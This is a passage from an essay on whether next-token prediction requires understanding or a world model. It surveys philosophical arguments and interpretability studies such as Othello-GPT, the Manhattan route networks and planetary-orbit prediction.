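The same network can thus be interpolating or extrapolating, depending on how one describes its data. This undermines arguments such as that of *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which states that next-token predictors cannot go beyond the convex hull in a language model's high-dimensional space. If the results for images carry over to text, nearly all new sentences are outside this hull, and the models already handle them.

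*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) gives another definition, which doesn't rely on geometry. It takes models that agree on every text the training source could have produced, and measures how much they can disagree about a text just outside that range. This captures the worry well, since the training data can't be used to determine which of these models is right. But someone has to specify the range, and a commenter on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* notes how hard this is when the training data include much of the internet.

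Patel asked Chollet why this should matter, since a model that has seen everything could do everything without extrapolating. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing, so no training set can cover everything that will come up. When they spoke, language models did badly on ARC. They have since come close to a perfect score on its second version, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Chollet had said beforehand that a high score would impress him less if developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles, so judging a score by his standard requires some knowledge of how the model was trained.

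### Borrowed intelligence

Another contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion wrote that the intelligence belongs to the people whose work the software aggregates, not to the software. On this view a language model relays other people's intelligence, as a telephone relays a clever remark. Block's table is the purest example, because its programmers thought of every reply.

We can test whether a model only passes on what people have written by asking for something none of them supplied. Open problems in mathematics are useful for this because they have no published answers. In early 2026, contributors to the same discussion considered AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One judged that these solutions fell between applying known techniques and finding new ones, but closer to the former. Even if a system borrows its techniques, it can't have copied an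 answer that nobody had. AI systems have since solved harder problems.

People count as intelligent even when they use techniques they learned from others. Almost everything an educated person knows came from someone else. When a girl who learned long division at school divides two numbers her teacher never saw, we still say that she did the division. Patel made this comparison to Chollet, pointing out that children learn algebra by practising the same kinds of problem for years, not by deriving it from axioms. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs stored knowledge to build on. So the fact that a model learned from human writing doesn't by itself mean that it only passes on what people wrote.

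The parallel also fails in other ways. A pupil sees perhaps a few hundred worked examples of a type of problem, whereas a model may have seen hundreds of thousands, possibly including the exam, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability when it comes from the model. The pupil also learns much that nobody writes down. According to one comment on Leiter Reports, law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that the models train on written judgments, which omit many of the considerations that influence a court. A young lawyer can learn these by working with judges, but a system that only passes on other people's text cannot.

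### Words without meanings

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a story to illustrate the charge that models have no access to meaning. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. Small talk goes well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

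Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. Text contains only one side of this relation, so they conclude that nothing can learn meaning from text alone. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues drew on this idea when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to how they usually combine, with no reference to meaning.

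One of the octopus story's two claims is that the octopus will eventually give itself away. This is a prediction about ability, and it depends on how much the octopus has overheard. Two islanders may never have mentioned bears, but the web is full of advice about bears and sticks, and current chatbots answer questions about them sensibly. A fairer test would use something people seldom write down. According to a comment on Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew good possums but mislabeled them, with "ear" pointing at a foot, for example. Someone replied that developers had added the image components to the language models as separate parts, and that better integration would probably fix the problem within one to three years. If so, the drawings are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text. But a fix that depends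 on training with pictures would not show that text was enough, and Bender and Koller's argument was about text alone.

The other claim is that even an octopus that *never* gave itself away would not understand. No conversation could test this claim, and it doesn't affect the quick-probe assumption.

### Can a trick work on every topic?

A trick normally works only under certain conditions. A magician can name the card you picked only if it came from his own deck. If he could do it with any deck, in any room, without preparation, it would be odd to call it a trick, because he would simply be able to tell which card you had picked. By the same reasoning, a method that works on every topic is a competence.

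Dennett's later work supports this view. He used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for cases like termites, which build elaborate mounds without a plan, and computers, which do arithmetic without knowing what numbers are. He also held that comprehension consists entirely of such competences. A critic can say that a language model is like the termites. A defender can reply that comprehension is made of competences, but then has to show that the model has enough of the right ones.

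A system could cover every topic and still be a trick in the magician's sense. For example, a huge collection of narrow rules might answer the usual questions about every subject but fail on the unusual ones.

Block would object even to a method with no limit. His lookup table can answer anything within its hour, and he still denied that it was intelligent because of how it produces the answers. One of the philosophers commenting on Leiter Reports defends this with an analogy. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you learned that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit. Similarly, it is reasonable to accept conversation as evidence of intelligence in a human being and ask for more from a machine that engineers trained on human conversation. This seems right as a point about evidence, but it leaves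 open which ways of producing answers should count against a machine that is not a lookup table.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands something to the extent that it makes its predictions from an internal model that captures real regularities. Following Dennett, he counts a pattern as real if it can be described more briefly than by listing the data, and if the description predicts better than chance. Pure memorisation fails this standard completely, but curve fitting can meet it at least partly, because a fitted curve can capture a regularity. Freeborn expects most neural networks to have what he calls fractured understanding, which consists of many pieces, each reliable within a small area, with few general principles to connect them. He worked this out on networks much simpler than language models, and he warns that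 whether a language model understands language is a separate question from whether it thereby understands the world. If he is right about the general pattern, the same model could understand suitcases fairly well and car washes hardly at all.

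## Why good prediction might require a model of the world

The defender's argument depends on the claim that predicting human writing well on every subject requires modelling what the writing is about. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this claim when Patel interviewed him in 2023. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it, he said. He accepted that this is statistics, but thought that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them. Text comes from people, so a good enough predictor would also have to work out their thoughts, feelings and ideas.

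For example, a shop receipt on a web page might list items at 3.20, 4.50 and 1.15, followed by the word "Total". Anyone who has seen many receipts will expect a number of roughly the right size, but to give 8.85 a high probability, a predictor has to do something equivalent to adding. The web is full of other documents whose parts depend on one another in different ways, such as train timetables, chess games and court judgments.

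### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict people could do better than people. Sutskever thought it could, because a good enough model could extrapolate to how someone with far greater mental ability than any real person would behave. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gave another reason in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*: predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

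His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. To write "8633, 89, 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. To predict the first prime, a model has to factor 8633, and with large primes factoring is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, but a predictor would have to foresee it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a person can make a mistake without any effort, but predicting *which* mistake they will make requires knowing them very well.

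Yudkowsky's point was that the difficulty of predicting text isn't limited by the intelligence of the people who wrote it, though he did not expect language models to factor large numbers. His argument is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than humans, but it shows only what perfect prediction would take. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. To play perfectly, you would have to break the encryption. But the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by a player who wins a third of the games, because guessing does equally well.

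### An ideal predictor in Turing's game

Long before ChatGPT, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney connected text prediction with the imitation game. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, imagined a machine that can compute P(s), the probability that a person would produce any given string of text s. If q is the conversation so far and a is a possible reply, the probability that a person would give this reply is

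P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Suppose a question has a probability of two in a billion, and the same question followed by "blue" has a probability of one in a billion. People then answer "blue" half the time. A machine that picks its replies with these probabilities gives each answer as often as people do, so a judge can't tell it apart from a person.

Mahoney assumed that the judge and the human player assign the same probabilities to answers, and that the judge notices any departure from them. Both assumptions make the game harder for the machine. Real people differ, so a judge will accept some variation, and may also overlook odd answers.

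The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a machine can win a Turing test without predicting perfectly, as Mahoney (1999) had already shown in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the judge knows that 70 percent of people answer a question with "tea" and 30 percent with "coffee". A machine that always says "tea" gives an answer the judge considers 70 percent likely, so its average penalty under the judge's probabilities is 0.36. Real people sometimes say "coffee", so their average is 0.61. The machine therefore seems more typically human than they do. A program could beat its human opponents this way, as GPT-4.5 did with its persona prompt, while being a worse model of human conversation than the argument requires.

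Mahoney's argument also assumes that the machine can compute P. Block's table could do this if it stored a probability with each reply, so the argument has to limit the machine's size to exclude tables. Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of AI because it is quick and objective to measure, and his benchmark also penalises size. It counts the decompression program along with the compressed file, so nobody can win by storing the text in the program. A compression program can encode a word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that word, so better prediction makes the file smaller. A word with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes three bits. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, −log₂ p is also the penalty used in language model training, apart from the base of the logarithm.

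In 1999 Mahoney tested seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*. He then scrambled the novels without changing the amount of information, swapping letters within words to disrupt spelling, whole words to disrupt grammar, or whole phrases to disrupt sense. The programs that compressed better, and so predicted better, relied more on grammar and sense, at least over the range tested. The best one still needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice*, whereas experiments in which people guessed or bet on the next character had given estimates of 1.3 bits or less for English narrative.

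*Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, a blog post by jacktlab, makes a similar argument using a thought experiment of Dennett's. Two boxes are connected by a wire. One button on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and the other always makes a green light flash. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits along the wire, and scientists who trace every circuit find no rule that connects the strings to the colours. The explanation is that each box contains a large database of facts. The first box sends an English sentence, true or false depending on the button, and the second checks it against its own database. The pattern has a very short description, "true sentences give red", but there is no hope of finding a short description in terms of circuits.

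According to jacktlab, if someone built a much smaller machine that predicted the lights, the best explanation would be that it had captured something like this rule. jacktlab applies the same reasoning to a model with 8 billion weights, concluding that it probably models what its training text means because it can't have memorised that text. The claim about memorisation is sound, but the conclusion about meaning is weaker, because a large number of narrow rules would also compress the text.

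### What minimises the loss

The average penalty per token is called the loss. A standard theorem makes precise what a model must do to minimise it. If P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's distribution, then

expected loss = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

The first term, the entropy of P, is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q). It measures the extra penalty for using the wrong probabilities. Suppose the next word after a certain passage is "rain" 80 percent of the time and "snow" 20 percent. The figures below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

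| Model's probabilities for rain and snow | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.592 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.140 | 0.640 |

The third model's overconfidence raises its loss more than the first model's excessive caution does. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the proof for next-token prediction, where both terms are averages over all possible preceding passages. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so only the true distribution minimises the loss.

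The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) applies the theorem's formula to complete texts. A model that gets each token's probability right also gets the probability of every paragraph and proof right. The theorem therefore also addresses the objection that a language model looks only one word ahead.

But this theorem is about the model's output, so any method of computing the right probabilities satisfies it. It also doesn't constrain what the model does with passages that the source of the text never produces.

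### Keeping track of hidden states

The argument that correct probabilities require a model of something behind the text applies only when the reader cannot see the state of the text's source. For example, a man might write one word in his diary every evening, "good" or "bad". He writes "bad" 10 percent of the time when he is healthy and 70 percent of the time when he is ill. His health has a 90 percent chance of staying the same from one evening to the next. A reader who sees only the diary starts out thinking that the man is equally likely to be healthy or ill, and then reads "bad".

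| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading the entry | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that he would write "bad" | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product of the two | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Probability for the next evening | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last row allows for a change of health overnight, which gives 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.20. The chance that the next entry is also "bad" is then 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.58, up from 0.40 before the reader saw anything.

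Counting the good and bad days would not be enough. After "good" and then "bad", the probability that he is ill the next evening is 0.70, but after "bad" and then "good" it is only 0.56. For the best possible prediction, the reader needs the probability of each hidden state given everything so far, which is called the belief state. In general, if the row of numbers η is the old belief state and x is the new token, the new belief state is

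η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the source produces x while moving from one particular state to another.

In the diary, anyone who knows the probability of "bad" can calculate the probability of illness from it. But for other sources, different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit". If a reader starts at an unknown point and sees "01", the next digit is the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The odds are the same if the reader sees "10", because the "0" may have been either the random digit or the start of the pattern. However, the digit after next is certain to be 0 only if the reader saw "01". A predictor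 that kept only the fifty-fifty forecast would therefore do worse one step later.

Shai and colleagues described Sutskever's intuition as "natural, but not formal" and tested a formal version. They generated training text from small artificial sources, so they knew the correct belief state at every point. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token. One source had three hidden states and three tokens. At each position the network computed 64 internal numbers, and Shai and colleagues fitted a linear formula to turn these into three probabilities, one for each hidden state. The correct belief states of this source form a fractal when plotted, and the probabilities from the formula reproduced it. The formula also worked on data they had not used to fit it. When they shuffled the belief states so that the states no longer matched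 the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

In another source, every third digit depended on the two random digits before it, and many belief states gave the same next-token prediction. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

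This is good evidence that training on the next token can produce more than a next-token forecast. But the sources had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make their predictions. For natural language, a full belief state would need more numbers than the network has room for, so the network could hold a compressed version at best.

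*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also limits this conclusion by proving that a network can predict every next token correctly even though the numbers that enter its final step are not a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer can look back at any earlier token. It could therefore redo the calculation from the full text at each step instead of maintaining a running summary. Teoh and colleagues also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. This improved its planning and reasoning, which suggests that ordinary next-token training had failed to teach it something useful.

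Whether a network without such a summary has a "world model" depends on the definition, and Zhu (2026) finds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term very loosely. In the weakest sense, every language model has one. Dubois (2026) shows in *From Tokens to States* that a language model fits the formal definition if the state of the world is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. Critics can accept this and still deny that the model has an internal state that tracks the situation behind the text, changes consistently as new information comes in, and contributes to the output. Such a state is useful for optimal prediction, but the theorems don't prove that a transformer must have one.

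### Agents that pursue many goals

Another theorem starts from success at reaching goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. An action taken in one state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state, then a second, then taking a certain action. It counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can then work out every transition probability p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

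√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about 30, the lever works about 30 percent of the time. The agent needs information about this probability to choose well, even though nobody has asked for it.

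Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The estimates were still accurate, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is often cited as showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the best controller acts deterministically, which is also true of a controller that always does the same thing. Their own theorem improves on it but assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Neither is true of most language model agents. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*,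 removes both assumptions and requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals, although the estimates are less accurate for agents that act at random.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a base model, which continues text and has no goals. It is more relevant to a language model that carries out long tasks for a user. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. That doesn't show that next-token prediction can do without one, because the agent only has to pick an action, while a language model has to produce a probability for every possible token.

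A more serious limitation is that "contain" has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their method looks only at choices, so it would recover the transition probabilities just as well from a gigantic table that lists a good action for every goal and every history. Still, a critic who accepts that a system can pursue all these goals has granted most of what Dennett claimed about its abilities.

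### How little a rare inference is worth

These theorems are about systems that are optimal or close to it in their predictions or actions. A trained language model is neither, and whether it learns a particular inference depends partly on how much that inference lowers the loss. Suppose an inference matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11 nats, but the average loss over all 10,000 tokens falls by only 0.00022 nats. If English carries about one bit per character and a token has about four characters, the unavoidable part of the loss is roughly 2.8 nats per token. That is more than ten thousand times the reduction from the inference, so a model could lack the inference and still have a nearly perfect average loss.

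The training loss gives every token equal weight, although people care about some tokens much more than others. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader gave the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi that ends with "the capital of". A person writing a test would ask for the missing country, but in training, predicting the word "the" counts just as much as predicting the country.

A partly successful shortcut further reduces the incentive to learn the proper inference. If a cue already raises the probability of the right token to 0.8, a proper inference that raises it to 0.9 lowers the average loss by another 0.000012 nats. This may be what happened with the car wash question. "Walk if it's near" gives the right answer for almost every errand, so working out where the car has to be would lower the loss very little.

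The incentive can also be strong. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates it for an artificial source in which a share ρ of the texts give correct answers and the rest give random ones. A predictor that can tell which kind of text it is reading saves nearly

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

nats per answer when there are many possible answers. If half the texts are correct, this is 0.69 nats, a large amount even if only one token in a hundred is such an answer. If 99 percent are correct, it falls to 0.06, because a predictor that trusts every text is rarely wrong.

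Rare inferences are also easier to learn than their small effect on the average loss suggests. Something that happens once in 10,000 tokens would appear 1.5 billion times in fifteen trillion tokens of training text. Each time the model misses it, the loss on that token is high, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. One ability can also help with many rare cases. Learning to add, for example, helps a model predict totals on receipts, in election results and in football tables. The calculation therefore shows that a low loss is weak evidence that a model has learned any particular rare inference, but not that models will fail to learn such inferences.

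### The source of the text and the world

Even a perfect predictor would track the hidden states of whatever produces the text, which aren't always those of the world the text describes. Predicting a horoscope requires information about what astrologers say about Scorpios, but not about people born in November. If every writer on a subject makes the same mistake, the best predictor of their writing will assign that mistake a high probability.

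Predictions can also be accurate when the model behind them is wrong. Teoh and colleagues mention Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and predicted what people saw in the sky quite well, but wrongly implied that the Moon is sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same text. Learning to predict that text can't single out one of them, so a model can at most learn distinctions that eventually affect what people write.

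For many subjects, though, what people write depends heavily on the facts. A match report usually has the right score because the reporter watched the match. Zhu points out that the web is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to continue them also learns something about what leads to what. In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) argues that language models learn which changes in a text make a difference to what follows, much as an experimenter learns by varying one condition at a time. Pietsch says this teaches them the causal structure of the text, which matches that of the world only if the training texts are suitably chosen. Sutskever's "underlying reality" therefore includes the habits of people who write about the world as well as the world itself.

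### Thinking like the writer or about the writer

A model might predict a writer's words by going through the same steps of thought as the writer, or by reasoning about the writer from outside. Yudkowsky had the second possibility in mind. An actress who plays someone prone to mistakes, for example, has to know which mistakes to make but need not be prone to them herself.

In his comment, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. He suggested comparing two ways of forecasting how a news story will turn out: having the model predict the outcome directly, and having it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. Christiano expected each method to be better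 in some ways, because models have picked up a lot about the news that no person knows.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who also commented on the post, thought that a predictor with limited resources would often do best to use the writer's own method. Suppose a shopkeeper always forgets to carry the one. The easiest way to predict his totals is to add as he does, with the same mistake. Predicting his random slips as well would take enormous effort for very little gain.

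Another commenter imagined a model trained only on chess games between humans. The commenter argued that it would have to become brilliant at chess to predict the moves of the champion Magnus Carlsen, but that it would learn to play like a human, and a chess engine built to win would beat it easily. Someone replied that game records often give the result before the moves. Given a record with "White wins" at the top, a good enough predictor would predict moves that lead to a win, and might play better than anyone in its training data. Both sides assumed that the model would be good at chess, and disagreed only about whether its ability would stop at the human level.

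A model that copies the writer's steps would be good enough for the quick-probe assumption if it could also apply them to new problems, as a pupil does with long division. But copying works best where people have written their steps down, and the earlier example of judges and young lawyers suggests that people often leave out the important ones. Christiano thought that a near-perfect predictor would have little need to copy, because it would be intelligent enough to work out what people will say. For models well short of that, he thought the question was empirical and couldn't be settled from the loss function alone.

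## What prediction teaches in small, fully known worlds

Christiano's question is hard to settle with web text, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a web page. For a board game, a short program can work out where every piece stands from the list of moves. Researchers have therefore trained networks to predict sequences from games, street maps and simulated solar systems, and compared what the networks learned with the known truth. This lets them check for a world model in the strict sense, an internal state that is consistent and that the network uses.

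### A board inside a network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't record.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each game was a string of at most 60 tokens, and each token stood for the square where a player placed a disc. They didn't give the network the rules or tell it which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time for the first version,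 5 percent for the second, and 93 percent for an untrained network.

To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues repeated the training without any game that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible openings, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still just 0.02 percent.

They then looked for the board inside the network with activation probes, small classifiers trained to read information from its internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only takes weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. It got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so it was not simply working out the board by itself.

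A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity in the middle of a game. They might pick a white disc and adjust the internal numbers until the probe read it as black. If the network was using this internal board, its next predictions should fit the altered position. In 1,000 such cases, they counted the legal moves that the network missed plus the illegal ones it predicted. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have memorized the right moves for it. The average for these was 0.06.

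Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probe had failed. It was trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe using the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Flipping a disc in the network's representation of the board also became simpler, requiring only the addition of a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity. This strengthens the original result, since a probe that only takes weighted sums can compute very little itself. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with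 very similar internal features.

### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to work out the colour of every square from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because it has only eight layers of computation and a game can have 60 moves.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network doesn't always need the board. They checked at which layer a probe could first read all 64 squares correctly, and at which layer the network's predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in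 late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network apparently uses both the board and simpler rules.

According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 LessWrong analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network's internal computations correspond to many narrow rules instead of one coherent model. An invented example is the rule that if a player has just played D3 and already has a disc on D5, D4 probably belongs to that player too. Enough rules of this kind could produce a nearly correct board.

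This is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that the network uses an internal board but not how it computes one. Narrow rules matter if they fail in some positions. Even at 99.6 percent accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77 percent of the time if the errors were independent. The errors probably occur together, which would make the true share of fully correct boards higher.

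Vafa and colleagues trained networks further to write out the whole board, and found that even the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. Still, what the networks had learned from move lists was useful for other tasks. A transformer trained first to predict moves and then to tell which colour had more discs was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one trained on the disc task from scratch.

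### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, introduced tests of whether a network's picture of its world is consistent and applied them to networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example named the start and destination, then listed the directions to take, such as north or east. One training set contained only the shortest routes, another contained the routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective length of the streets, and a third contained routes that wandered at random.

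All three networks did well on the first tests. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted turns were legal, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid, even though the test trips were not in the training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' activity.

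Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned the state of a game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. They also prove that a model whose next-token predictions are *exactly* right about what is legal must be right about every longer sequence. But a model can make nearly right predictions, as the random program does, without any information about the board.

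Their tests therefore look at longer continuations. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, two states of a finite system are really different only if some sequence of steps is possible from one and not from the other. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. Every series of turns open to one is also open to the other, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations for both. The compression test measures how often it does, counting a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its turns a probability above 1 percent.

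The distinction test compares two taxis that are at different corners or have different destinations, so some continuations are possible for only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network detects. Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real. A network that treated all corners alike would score perfectly on compression but have zero recall, so both tests are necessary.

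To see whether inconsistency matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there. The last three columns give the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
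|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

They also drew the map implied by each network's directions. The drawing program started from the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a route could not be explained without one. Even the network trained on random routes produced a map full of streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

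The compression test is very strict, however. A pair of routes fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the map is wrong. The same network scored 100 percent when tested only one turn ahead. The detours are stronger evidence because they show the network failing at the task itself.

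They also show that a good quick probe can reveal what a network hasn't learned. Like Great Falls, the first network can pass only as long as the visitor keeps to the list. A passenger who asked only for ordinary directions would think it had learned Manhattan's streets, but one who insisted on a few wrong turns would soon find out that it hadn't.

### The same tests on other models

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The championship version scored 0.00 for compression. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the random-games version still completed 97 percent of games without an illegal move, while the championship version completed only 5 percent. The two versions had the same design and training objective,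 and both played legal games when no moves were replaced. A model can therefore predict accurately with or without a consistent world model.

The difference must come from the training data, but the random games were more varied and about 180 times more numerous, so either variety or quantity could explain it. The taxi results suggest that variety matters more. The network trained on routes with traffic was much larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had 14 times as many training tokens, but it did no better. Shortest routes rarely include a wrong turn or a way back from one. Championship players similarly avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games gets few examples of the positions that follow a bad move.

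Large language models have failed the compression test too. The taxi study tested several of them on puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every puzzle in which the clues determined who sat where. It was also given pairs of clue sets that were worded differently but allowed the same seating arrangements, so it should have treated both sets alike. For about four in five pairs, it accepted some further statement as possible after one set but ruled it out after the other.

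### Kepler or Newton

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary paths learns Newton's law or Kepler's ellipses. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), including in systems it had not seen.

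Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had worked out Newton's law by looking at how it learned a new task, predicting forces. They call this test an inductive bias probe, though unlike an activation probe it doesn't read the network's internal activity. A network that has worked out Newton's law should need only a few examples of forces to fill in the rest. After further training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

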